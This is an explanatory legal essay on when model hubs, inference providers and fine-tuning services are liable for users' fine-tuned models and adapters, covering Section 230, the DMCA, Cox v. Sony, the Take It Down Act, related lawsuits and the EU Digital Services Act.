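# Intermediary liability and platforms that host fine-tuned AI models

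## How fine-tuned models are hosted, and what intermediary liability means

Intermediary liability law determines when a business is legally responsible for what other people do with its service. The classic intermediaries are internet access providers, web hosts, forums and video sites. They carry far more user material than their staff could review, and since the 1990s courts and legislatures have had to decide whether the victim of a libel or the owner of a pirated film can sue the intermediary as well as the user responsible.

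A newer group of intermediaries lets customers share, run and train AI models, many of which are altered versions of someone else's. Most alterations are harmless, but some let a model make sexual images of real people, copy a living artist's work, or answer requests that the original developer had trained it to refuse. If the law held platforms responsible for such models, each platform's response would depend a good deal on what it can see and control.

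### Base models, fine-tuned models, adapters and merges

A model consists mostly of its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers set during training. A base model is one that other people modify, usually a large model that a developer has trained at great expense on a broad collection of text or images. A fine-tuned model is a base model trained further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as medical notes or one cartoonist's drawings. Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a file as large as the original.

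An adapter gets a similar effect from a much smaller file. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the base model's weights unchanged. Suppose one layer of the model multiplies its input by W, a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. LoRA trains two smaller grids, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), and the model then uses W + BA in place of W. The product BA is as large as W, but the adapter file stores only A and B, which together have about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of W. An adapter does nothing until the user loads it together with the base model.

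People also merge models, combining the weights of two or more (often by a weighted average) with no further training, and quantise them, storing the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. The resulting models can be modified again. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the links between parent and derivative across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. One IBM language model, Granite 3.1, had 146 derivatives. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 all descended from two of those eighteen. Merging makes ancestry more complicated because a merged model has several parents.

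### One adapter, from training to use

Suppose a fan wants to imitate a working illustrator's style. The fan collects sixty of her drawings, captions each one, and trains a LoRA adapter on FLUX.1-dev, the image model with the most direct descendants in the data of Laufer and colleagues. The fan can do this on a home graphics card or pay a company to do it, and the result is one small file either way.

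The fan then opens a repository (a folder with a version history) on a model hub, uploads the file and writes a model card, the page that describes it to visitors. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* recommends that a card set out the model's intended uses, limitations and training data. The uploader can also name the base model, and the site's software works out whether the upload is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantised copy. All of this relies on the uploader's own account, and many uploaders don't write a card. Laufer and colleagues found one on 67% of models.

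Once a stranger downloads the adapter, they can run it offline as often as they like, and the hub's operator learns nothing more about it. Another user may merge it with other adapters and upload the result under a new name, perhaps on another site. Conditions on use tend to get dropped as models are modified and shared again. In the Hugging Face data, model cards became shorter with each generation and relied more on templates, while licences drifted from restrictive towards permissive, sometimes in breach of the parent model's terms. If the fan's card said "not for commercial use", the card for a merge two generations later may well omit it.

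People without a suitable computer can still use the adapter through a web page or a paid service that loads it, takes a written prompt and returns a picture.

### What each kind of platform sees and controls

A model hub hosts files uploaded by third parties. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) treats this as the key feature of these businesses, and it is also the source of their legal exposure. The hub's operator can see an adapter's name, model card, comments, download count and the account that uploaded it. The operator can delete the file, hide it from search or put it behind an access form, but cannot see what people do with copies they have downloaded. Reading the file reveals little because it is a table of numbers, so someone has to load and run the adapter to find out what images it produces.

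An inference provider runs the model on its own machines and sends back the output. Every prompt and picture passes through its hardware, so it can log them, filter them, refuse a request or close an account. It can also withdraw the adapter from all its customers at once by unloading it, whereas a hub cannot withdraw a file that people have already downloaded.

A fine-tuning service receives the training data, here the sixty drawings and their captions, before the adapter exists, and it can test the adapter before handing it over. The contract determines what the service can see after that. If the customer takes the weights away, the service, like a hub, can't see how they are used. If it also runs the finished model for the customer, it is an inference provider too.

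Hugging Face has been all of these. In July 2026 it hosted more than 2.9 million models, nearly a million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces, according to *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit of sexual image tools on the site for the organisation AI Forensics. Gorwa and Veale reported just over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023. The chip maker NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Huang (2026), wrote that Hugging Face had more than 18 million users.

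The hub is the core of that business. Spaces are small web applications that let a visitor try a model in the browser. Users write them, but they can run on Hugging Face's own computers. According to its *Hub documentation*, the company offers graphics processors that it assigns to a Space on demand. It is then both storing a user's code and producing the output. Gorwa and Veale also describe AutoTrain, a 2023 product that let a customer upload a dataset and get back a trained, working model without writing any code. The illustrator's imitator could in principle have trained, stored and run the adapter on one company's machines.

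These roles also change with business arrangements. *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026) announced in November that language model requests made through Hugging Face's Inference Providers service would now go to OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of more than 80 outside providers. Hugging Face receives those requests, but another business runs the model. If a statute imposed duties on "the host" or "the provider", lawyers would have to work out which of these companies it meant.

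Most models on a hub are rarely downloaded. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's own summer figures, 85.6% of the models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. A hub earns next to nothing from a rarely downloaded model, yet inspecting it costs about as much as inspecting a popular one of the same kind. Safety-stripped models, which are open models that someone has altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests, can also be popular. The trending list on Hugging Face's *Models* page has included one, an "uncensored" edition of the image model Qwen-Image-2.1, with 2.18 million downloads.

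### Whose wrong, and how much fault

Direct liability is responsibility for one's own wrong. If the fan infringes the illustrator's copyright by copying her drawings, the fan is directly liable. Secondary liability is responsibility for someone else's wrong because the defendant helped with it, had control over it or profited from it. It normally depends on the other person having committed a wrong, so if what the fan did was lawful, the hub is not secondarily liable.

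A hub that stores a file the user chose looks like a candidate for secondary liability. The other platforms are harder to classify. When an inference provider's machines generate the infringing picture, the illustrator can argue that the company made the copy itself. She can make the same argument about a training service that puts her sixty drawings on its own disks.

The law must also decide how much fault to require. Under an intent standard, the hub is liable only if it meant the wrong to happen, for instance by advertising itself as the place to get imitations of living artists. Under a knowledge standard, it is liable if it knew about the wrong and did nothing. In the 1999 English case *Godfrey v Demon Internet*, for example, someone impersonating a physics lecturer posted a defamatory message to a newsgroup. The lecturer asked the internet provider to remove it, and the provider left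 it up. The court held that the provider could be liable from the time he complained.

Negligence does not require knowledge. The test is what a reasonably careful operator would have done, so a hub that never looked may be liable if a sensible check would have found the problem. Most of the argument in a negligence case would be over the hard question of what counts as a sensible check on one file among three million. Under strict liability, the operator must pay for the harm however careful it was. Legislatures can also combine elements of these standards. Under Japan's provider liability law, in force since 2002, a host can be liable only if it had the technical means to remove the material and either knew of it or could reasonably have known.

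The liability standard determines how much an operator needs to find out about the models it hosts. Strict liability gives it a reason to learn as much as it can about every model, or to host fewer. A knowledge standard lets it wait for complaints and can even make it unwise to inspect its models, since an inspection may give it the knowledge that makes it liable.

### Notice and takedown, step by step

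A safe harbour is a rule that shields an intermediary from liability if it meets stated conditions. Often it must remove material after a complaint, as under the American Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Section 230, the main American shield for claims other than copyright, has no such requirement. In the illustrator's case, the procedure would run roughly as follows.

1. She finds the adapter and sends the hub a notice that identifies the file, lists the drawings she says it copies and states that she gave no permission.
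2. The hub now knows about this particular file. If it removes the adapter promptly, it keeps its shield. If it leaves the adapter up, it loses the shield for that file.
3. The hub removes the adapter and tells the fan why.
4. The fan may send a counter-notice, a formal reply asking for restoration, perhaps on the ground that the adapter reproduces only a style and that copyright does not protect style.
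5. The hub forwards the reply to the illustrator. If she does not sue within a set period, the hub can put the file back and remain protected.

The hub never has to decide who is right. If it ignores the notice, it loses the shield but can still argue in court that the adapter is lawful, or that its own part was too small to make it liable. But making that argument costs money, while removing one obscure file costs almost nothing.

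Lawmakers designed the takedown procedure for things like songs and photographs, and it fits models less well. The complaint affects only one repository, so downloaded copies and merges under other names remain. An inference provider sends its output to the customer within seconds and has no lasting picture to take down, so it can at most block the adapter or the kind of prompt. A fine-tuning service may never receive a notice, because the illustrator has no way of knowing that a private customer has sent it her drawings.

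### A model as content and a model as tool

A more basic difficulty is identifying what the illustrator is complaining about. Gorwa and Veale argue that a model can both contain content and serve as a tool, and that each raises separate problems for moderation.

The case for calling a model content starts from memorisation. Models can reproduce parts of their training data word for word or nearly so. Gorwa and Veale cite a finding that GPT-J, an open language model, had memorised at least 1% of its training text. They compare such a model to a compressed file. An archive of illegal images isn't innocent merely because the recipient has to unpack it, and if a simple prompt can retrieve a drawing from the adapter, the hub is in effect hosting the drawing. This seems right when the prompt really is simple, but the case is much weaker if the picture emerges once in ten thousand attempts, from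 a prompt that only an expert would write.

More often the model produces something that was never in the training data but expresses the same thing, such as a new picture in the illustrator's exact manner, a real person's voice saying new words, or a biography pieced together from scattered facts. Gorwa and Veale call this semantic reconstruction, and its legal status varies with the country and the kind of right at stake. The law on intimate images raises a similar question. Where a statute forbids a fake nude of a real woman, Gorwa and Veale leave open whether a model counts as the forbidden image once someone bundles it with a prompt that produces her, once such prompts circulate in public, or as soon as it is able to generate such an image. A hub that sees neither the training data nor the prompts could not easily apply any of these tests.

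When the model is seen as a tool, the issue is instead what people use it for. Gorwa and Veale set out three ways for a platform to judge this. It can look at intended use, based on the model card, title and description. It can act on realised use, stepping in once it learns that people are misusing the model, whatever the developer intended. Or it can assess potential use, based on what the model can do and how great the risk to society would be. They observe that these tests resemble the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability, respectively.

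The first two comparisons hold up well, but the third is looser. Strict liability applies after harm has occurred, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it, while a moderator who weighs likely uses against their dangers is doing something closer to what a court does in a negligence case. Showing that its assessment was reasonable could protect a hub under a negligence rule but not under strict liability.

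Gorwa and Veale consider intended use the easiest of these tests for a marketplace to apply, because the others require foresight, monitoring of the outside world or the skill to appraise evidence of harm. That is true of a hub, which has little to go on except the model card. An inference provider is better placed to judge realised use, since the misuse happens on its own machines. A fine-tuning service may have the best evidence of intention, because training images are harder to disguise than a model card. Sixty drawings by one illustrator, or sixty photographs of one woman, reveal a good deal about what the customer wants to make.

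## United States law on platforms that host, run or train models for others

No single rule in American law covers hubs that host model adapters. If an illustrator sues a hub for copyright infringement, the hub will rely on the DMCA and on a 2026 Supreme Court ruling about secondary liability. If a woman sues over an adapter that makes fake nudes of her, or a man sues over a fine-tuned chatbot that called him a thief, the hub will rely on Section 230. Since May 2026, another federal statute has required many platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours, and states have begun to legislate against the tools that make them.

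### The elements of Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, a year after a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's libel, partly because it moderated its message boards. That ruling made it legally safer for services not to moderate. Under Section 230, no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" counts as the publisher or speaker of information that another "information content provider" supplied. Reason magazine gives the standard example of a libel on Facebook, for which the person who committed it is responsible and Facebook's owner, Meta, is not.

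According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*, a defendant seeking immunity under Section 230 must establish that it provides or uses an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information at issue, and that the information came from a different information content provider.

Since *Zeran v. America Online* in 1997, federal courts have generally held that a host keeps its Section 230 protection even if it knows about unlawful content and ignores a complaint, so the internet provider in the English *Godfrey* case would probably have won in the United States. Inspecting uploads also carries little risk, because another part of Section 230 protects good-faith removal. An American hub's position under this statute is therefore much the same whether it studies its models closely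 or ignores them.

Section 230 gives no defence against federal criminal charges, intellectual property claims or, since a 2018 amendment known as FOSTA, certain claims about sex trafficking. The intellectual property exception covers the illustrator's copyright claim. It may also help people whose faces appear in adapters, since many states give individuals a right to control the commercial use of their likeness. The federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and its neighbours held in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) that such a right counts as intellectual property. The appeals court for California and the western states reads the exception as covering only federal rights, so a platform sued there by an actor over a state likeness right could still raise a Section 230 defence.

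### A hub that stores an adapter

Hubs, inference providers and online fine-tuning services all easily meet the first element, because the statutory definition covers any service that gives multiple users access to a computer server.

A hub that only stores files should also meet the third element, because the fan made the adapter. Courts have applied Section 230 to software that other people wrote. In *Ginsberg v. Google* (2022), for example, a California federal court dismissed a suit that sought to make Google remove the messaging app Telegram from its store. An adapter seems no less "informational" than an app, although a plaintiff could argue that weights are a product and not "information".

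A hub can still lose protection by helping to make the content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a flat-sharing site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation, whether they had children and whom they would live with. The appeals court held that the site had partly developed the resulting discriminatory profiles. The site kept its protection for an open comments box, because users chose what to write there. By the same reasoning, a hub would take a greater risk by inviting uploaders to pick a real actress's name and a sexual category from menus than by letting them describe a model in their own words.

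Most argument is now about the second element. A claim that the hub should have deleted a file treats it as a publisher, because publishers decide what to carry, but a claim about the hub's own product may not. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, and the appeals court let the negligent design claim go ahead. The law firm Quinn Emanuel lists this among several cases in which plaintiffs overcame a Section 230 defense by suing over product design or a platform's own conduct.

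Two members of Myanmar's Rohingya minority sued Meta over the design of Facebook's algorithms, and in April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, rejected an argument that would have let them avoid Section 230 immunity, as internetcases' *Posts tagged with "Section 230"* reports. So a plaintiff probably can't avoid Section 230 by calling a hub's failure to delete an adapter a design defect. A claim about how the hub ranks models in its search results would also be difficult, but a claim about a tool that the hub's own engineers built would have better prospects.

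### Whose content the output is

An inference provider has more difficulty satisfying the third element. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, and the provider's machines create a new picture from a line of text.

The main argument against protecting AI output is that Section 230 immunity is for platforms that passively host what others provide. *Defamation by chatbot*, in the *Daily Journal*, stresses this point and discusses a suit by a Minnesota solar company. The company alleges that Google's AI Overview (the generated summary above search results) showed potential customers a false claim that the state attorney general had sued it for deceptive practices. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point in a non-binding remark at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, suggesting that AI-written poetry goes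 beyond selecting or digesting other people's content and so falls outside the statute.

In March 2026, a court came close to the question in *Bouck v. Meta*, a suit over fraudulent advertisements on Meta's services. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative AI had helped write the advertisements. According to the law firm Katten in *Kattison Avenue* (2026), the judge concluded that Section 230 would not shield Meta if its tools had "literally" generated the fraudulent images and text. The advertisers had supplied the idea and asked for the result, but that did not make the content wholly theirs.

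The case for extending Section 230 protection to generative AI platforms starts from the user's role. Crowell & Moring make this case in *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, drawing on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court described recommendation algorithms as passive and agnostic about content. *Taamneh* is weak support, because the Court decided it under an anti-terrorism law, not Section 230, and because recommending an existing video differs from making a new one. The text of Section 230 is better support. Its definition of a covered service includes suppliers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest" content, or reorganise and translate it, so Congress plainly expected these services to do some processing.

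The argument is strongest for a provider that loads adapters for its customers. Suppose a user uploads an adapter trained on one woman's photographs, prompts for a nude picture and receives one. The user, or whoever trained the adapter, supplied her face and the sexual request, while the provider ran the same computation it would run for a picture of a landscape. Under *Roommates.com* a defendant must contribute to what makes the content unlawful, and the provider can argue that it did not. This defence is much weaker if the provider's own base model generates a false claim that a real man committed a crime, because the unlawful element then comes from the model.

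I expect many courts would reject even the stronger version, since "in part" is easy to satisfy and the company's own machines generated the image. According to Munger, Tolles & Olson's summary of an article by the lawyers Blavin and Nguyen (*Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230*, 2026), courts have become more reluctant to apply the immunity to generative AI at the motion to dismiss, when a judge can end a case before the parties exchange evidence.

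A platform denied Section 230 immunity can still win the case. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the *Bouck* judge later dismissed the suit because federal securities law displaced the plaintiffs' claims.

A fine-tuning service falls between a hub and an inference provider. The customer chooses the sixty photographs that make the adapter objectionable, but the company's software produces the weights, so the company at least partly creates the file. The company may also fail the second element. It publishes nothing if it hands the adapter privately to one customer, and a claim that it carelessly trained a tool for abuse concerns its own conduct.

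### The copyright safe harbour

Section 512 of the DMCA contains several safe harbours. The one for hubs covers material that a service stores at a user's direction, and the hub must meet these conditions:

- It has registered an agent with the Copyright Office to receive complaints.
- It does not know of the infringing material, or of facts that make the infringement obvious, or it removes the material promptly once it does.
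- It removes material promptly after a valid notice.
- It does not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.
- It has adopted, and reasonably carries out, a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances".

The statute does not require a hub to search for infringement. It also does not define "repeat infringer", so each hub must decide how many complaints about one uploader are too many. A fan who sends a counter-notice must declare under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The illustrator then has 10 to 14 business days to sue. An anonymous fan may well prefer to lose the adapter, even when the notice is wrong.

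Courts have been fairly generous to hosts that follow these rules. Debevoise's *Copyright's Big Year* (2026) reports two major rulings in 2025 that upheld strong protection for platforms such as the video site Vimeo. But the formalities still matter. In July 2026, EVOX Productions, a California company that licenses photographs of cars, sued Hugging Face, Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt. Its *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026) alleges that Hugging Face hosted the Stanford Cars dataset, which contains 225 EVOX photographs, and distributed it more than 5,000 times before registering a DMCA agent on April 17, 2025. If that is right, the safe harbour would not cover those earlier downloads.

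Hugging Face did not answer EVOX Productions' copyright complaint in time, and the court clerk entered a default, according to *EVOX Productions secures default in copyright suit v. Hugging Face* (2026) on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI litigation. A default records the failure to respond. It is not a judgment for damages, and the court can set it aside for good cause.

The storage safe harbour fits the other platforms poorly. Courts have extended "storage" to include automatic steps such as converting a video for playback, and a hub that converts an adapter's file format could rely on those cases. Generating a new picture is much further from storage. A fine-tuning service could claim the safe harbour for the drawings its customer uploads, but less easily for the copies it makes during training.

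### Whether a model file infringes

EVOX's claim about the dataset is simple because the dataset contains the photographs. To make a claim about an adapter, the illustrator would have to show either that the file is a copy of her drawings or that people use it to infringe.

Artists have had some early success with the first argument. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a group of illustrators sued the companies behind Stable Diffusion, an openly released image model. The Art Newspaper (2024) reported that Judge William Orrick intended to let claims of direct and induced infringement proceed because the artists had plausibly alleged that the model stored copies of their work. He did so in his final order that August. *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (IPWatchdog, 2024) quotes a passage indicating that, in the judge's view, whether distributing the model was direct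 infringement or inducement depended on how Stable Diffusion works.

The evidence on whether image models store copies of their training images is mixed. EVOX quotes Stability AI's former chief executive, Emad Mostaque, as saying that the company compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. This can't be literally true of billions of images. EVOX also cites *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues obtained about a hundred near-identical copies of training images from Stable Diffusion. They generated 175 million images from the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, because those were the most likely to be copied. An adapter trained repeatedly on sixty drawings might well memorise a larger share of its data, and the illustrator could test this by prompting it.

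EVOX accuses Hugging Face of direct infringement over the dataset, but of contributory infringement, a form of secondary liability, for hosting Stable Diffusion. The distinction may matter less for a takedown notice. The DMCA lets a complainant identify material that is "the subject of infringing activity" as well as material that infringes, so the illustrator can send a notice without settling what the weights contain. But if the adapter only imitates her style, there may be no infringement. Stability AI makes a version of this argument in its motion to dismiss EVOX's suit. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) summarises the company's argument as being that EVOX wants to own a photographic "look" made of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. The court has scheduled a hearing for January 11, 2027.

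### Cox v. Sony and contributory liability

Before 2026, a service that knew about specific copyright infringement and kept helping the infringer could be liable for contributory infringement. This gave hosts a strong incentive to obey takedown notices. *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* has removed much of that incentive.

Cox, an internet service provider, received at least 163,148 notices of infringement over two years and closed 32 subscribers' accounts for infringement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A jury found Cox liable and awarded the record companies $1 billion. An appeals court upheld the finding of contributory infringement because Cox had kept serving customers it knew were infringers.

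On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that contributory infringement requires intent, which a plaintiff can prove only by showing that the defendant induced the infringement, for instance by encouraging it, or provided a service tailored to infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes a tailored service as one with no substantial lawful use. Cox had neither induced infringement nor provided such a service. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but wrote separately that other forms of secondary liability should survive, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

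The record companies had argued that Congress would not have created a safe harbour for services that faced no liability without it, but the Court was not persuaded. According to internetcases' *AI model training case raising DMCA anticircumvention issues moves forward*, the DMCA creates safe harbours but does not itself make a service liable for failing to qualify for them.

A general-purpose hub is in a good position under this test, since most of its models have lawful uses and it does not ask anyone to infringe. To show that Hugging Face induced infringement, EVOX cites, among other things, a post on X in which Hugging Face said it was looking forward to Stable Diffusion's release. That post shows enthusiasm for an image model, which is very different from encouraging people to copy photographs of cars. A site that advertised "any living artist's style, free" would be much more exposed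 to liability.

The tailored-service test could be riskier for platforms if plaintiffs can apply it to one feature at a time. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors alleged that NVIDIA gave customers scripts whose sole purpose was to download and prepare The Pile, a dataset containing pirated books. NVIDIA replied that the scripts belonged to a general toolkit for building language models. In May 2026 the judge considered the scripts alone and let the claim proceed. The illustrator might argue that the fan's adapter also has only one purpose. But the hub received the adapter from a user, whereas NVIDIA allegedly wrote and supplied its scripts, and the hub's own service is the whole site. A fine-tuning company that sold a ready-made "copy this artist" option would be in a position more like NVIDIA's.

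The law is less clear when a hub ignores a specific complaint. In *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*, a photographer had sent more than 100 notices about his pictures and alleged that Twitter did nothing. Six days after *Cox*, a California judge let all his copyright claims proceed, noting that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit takes this to mean that ignoring concrete notices can still create liability. The ruling is hard to reconcile with a test under which knowledge alone is not enough for liability, and higher courts may not follow it. One real difference, though, is that a host can delete a single file, whereas an access provider can only cut off a household.

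In *Cox*, the Supreme Court reviewed only contributory liability, so vicarious liability remains, and it requires neither knowledge nor intent. A defendant is vicariously liable if it can supervise the infringement and has a direct financial interest in it. A hub can delete files, so it may well meet the first requirement, but the second is harder to prove. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style LLC et al. v. Meta Platforms Inc. et al* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the music publisher's vicarious claim because the publisher had not connected Meta's advertising and subscription income to the publisher's songs. The illustrator would have the same difficulty proving a financial interest if she sued a hub that offers the adapter for free. She would have a stronger case against an inference provider that charged a fee for each picture the adapter made.

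Platforms can also still be sued for direct infringement. An inference provider will argue that the user makes the copy, citing *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings*, a 2008 ruling that a cable company's customers, not the company, made the recordings on its remote video recorder. Stability AI makes a similar argument in the EVOX case. The comparison is imperfect because someone recording a programme knows what they are copying, while someone typing a prompt may not know that the resulting picture resembles a protected work. Because damages can reach $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed, most hubs will probably keep honouring takedown notices, although *Cox* makes it easier for them to refuse doubtful ones.

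### The Take It Down Act

Congress chose a stricter procedure for intimate images. The Take It Down Act, which became law on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate images, whether real or synthetic. Its duties for platforms took effect a year later. A covered platform must give people a way to report such an image, explain the process clearly, and remove the image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties and invites complaints about platforms that have not set up such a process (FTC, 2026). Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation.

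The Act has no counter-notice procedure, so an uploader who thinks a removal request is false has no statutory way to get the picture back. The platform is not liable for removing a lawful picture in good faith, but it risks a penalty if it refuses a valid request.

A model hub must comply with the TAKE IT DOWN Act only if it is a covered platform. According to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, the definition includes websites and online services that primarily provide a forum for user-generated content. Orrick read this broadly. A public model hub probably qualifies because users post models, comments and sample pictures there. A company that sells access to a model through a programming interface probably doesn't, because its customers don't share anything with one another there. The Act also covers services that regularly publish or host non-consensual intimate images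 as part of their business.

Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* describes the Act's removal duty as covering intimate visual depictions and identical copies of them. A hub must therefore remove fake nudes of a woman that appear as samples on an adapter's page. It is much less clear that it must remove the adapter itself, even if the adapter was trained on her photographs and users could download it to make more fake nudes.

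She does have a textual argument that the adapter is itself a visual depiction. The Act takes its definition of an intimate visual depiction from a 2022 statute, which relies on the law against child abuse images. That law counts stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image" as a visual depiction. An adapter is stored data, and with the base model and a prompt it yields an image of her. But the phrase most naturally describes a photograph saved as a file, which opens as one particular picture. An adapter can produce any number of pictures, and none of them exists until someone enters a prompt. The narrower reading seems more likely to prevail, particularly where a penalty is at stake. Even under the wider reading, a merge that included her adapter would not be an identical copy.

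### State laws and proposals in Congress

States can avoid this difficulty by regulating the tool. Minnesota has passed a law banning "nudify" apps, which let users create explicit deepfakes, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026). A ban like this applies most naturally to a business that runs the model and returns the picture, because that business offers the banned function itself.

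Applying such a law to a hub would be harder. Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws, and a hub that stores a stranger's nudification adapter would argue that the state was punishing it for publishing someone else's information. The operator of a nudify app could not argue this as easily because its own service makes the image. State law may therefore do more to control hosted inference than storage, even though anyone can run a stored adapter on their own computer.

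Congress could remove the obstacle that Section 230 poses to plaintiffs. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to withdraw Section 230 immunity from claims involving the "use or provision" of generative AI by an online service. The word "provision" might have covered hubs as well as companies that run models, but the bill did not pass. In December 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham proposed repealing the whole section two years after enactment, to force Congress to negotiate a replacement. Even after repeal, plaintiffs would still need to prove negligence, defamation or some other wrong, and courts would have to decide what care a hub owes to people its users harm.

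### The class action against xAI and Stability AI

One lawsuit tests how far a developer is liable for a model after releasing it. In March 2026 three people sued xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok and now part of SpaceX, in a California federal court. They alleged that others had used Grok to turn real photographs of them into sexual images of children. Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser say in *LCHB Files Class Action OBO Minor Victims* (2026) that xAI also profited by licensing its technology to third-party apps. In July the plaintiffs amended the complaint to add two more victims and a second defendant, Stability AI.

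The claims against the two companies differ in a way that matters for model platforms. One of the new plaintiffs says her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 images from a photograph taken when she was 11. xAI runs Grok on its own systems, so it could in principle have refused his prompts, and it held records that could identify him. The law firm Lieff Cabraser alleges that xAI reported only the original photograph to the national clearing house for such material and left investigators' requests for his location data unanswered for weeks.

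Stability AI had no comparable control, because other people downloaded Stable Diffusion and ran it themselves. The plaintiffs therefore focus on what the company did before and at release. They allege that it trained early versions on a dataset known to contain child abuse images and published the weights without adequate safeguards. According to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, they also say that version 2.0 had stronger protections, which the company rolled back after users complained. App makers then built nudification services on its models. If the plaintiffs can prove the rollback, it may be their best evidence, because it would show that Stability AI had a safer design and abandoned it.

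The plaintiffs sue under the federal trafficking statute, state law and Masha's Law, which gives victims of child sexual exploitation a civil claim for damages. They propose one nationwide class against each company, with Tennessee subclasses. The case is at the pleading stage, and the claims against Stability AI remain allegations. In a separate proposed class action over Grok deepfakes, brought by women, a California judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports.

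Causation may be the plaintiffs' main difficulty with Stability AI. An app maker, who may have removed the remaining safeguards, and a user, who chose to commit a crime, both acted between the company's release of the weights and the creation of any one image. The plaintiffs will answer that the actions of both were foreseeable. Section 230 should matter less here than it would for a hub, because Stability AI trained and published its own model. The plaintiffs have not sued a hub, but one sued over the same file would argue that it neither trained nor published the model.

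## European, British and Chinese law, and the first rulings on user-trained models

An American hub can ignore a complaint that an adapter defames someone and keep its Section 230 protection. In the European Union, the same hub would probably lose its protection if it ignored a well-founded complaint about defamation, copyright or intimate images. Gorwa and Veale wrote in 2024 that model marketplaces fell into a gap between platform law and AI law. That gap has since narrowed, as the EU now bans AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, and a Chinese court has held a platform liable for an adapter that its users trained.

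### The Digital Services Act's hosting shield

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, treats a business that stores information at a user's request as a host. A host is not liable for illegal content if it does not know about the content, or if it removes it quickly after finding out. In a claim for damages, the host also loses protection when it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Illegal content means any information that breaks EU law or a member state's law, either in itself or through its connection with an activity such as a sale. An adapter could therefore be illegal content because of what the file contains or what the uploader is offering.

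The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, limits the shield to hosts that stay neutral. It held in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) that eBay could lose protection by helping sellers promote particular offers. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021) it accepted that a video site does not learn which uploads are illegal just by indexing and recommending them automatically. A hub should therefore keep its protection if it sorts adapters by download count, but might lose it if its staff choose an adapter that imitates an actress for the home page.

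Every host must let people report illegal content electronically. A notice should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location and include the sender's name and email address, except in child abuse cases. The host is treated as knowing about the illegal content only if a diligent operator could tell from the notice that it was illegal without a detailed legal examination. A notice linking to an adapter named after a real woman, with fake nudes of her as samples, would meet that test. The illustrator's complaint often would not, because the operator would first have to work out whether the weights contain her drawings or only allow the model to imitate her style. A European hub can therefore leave a doubtful adapter up with less risk than the DMCA's procedure suggests, although few operators will want to go to court over one obscure file.

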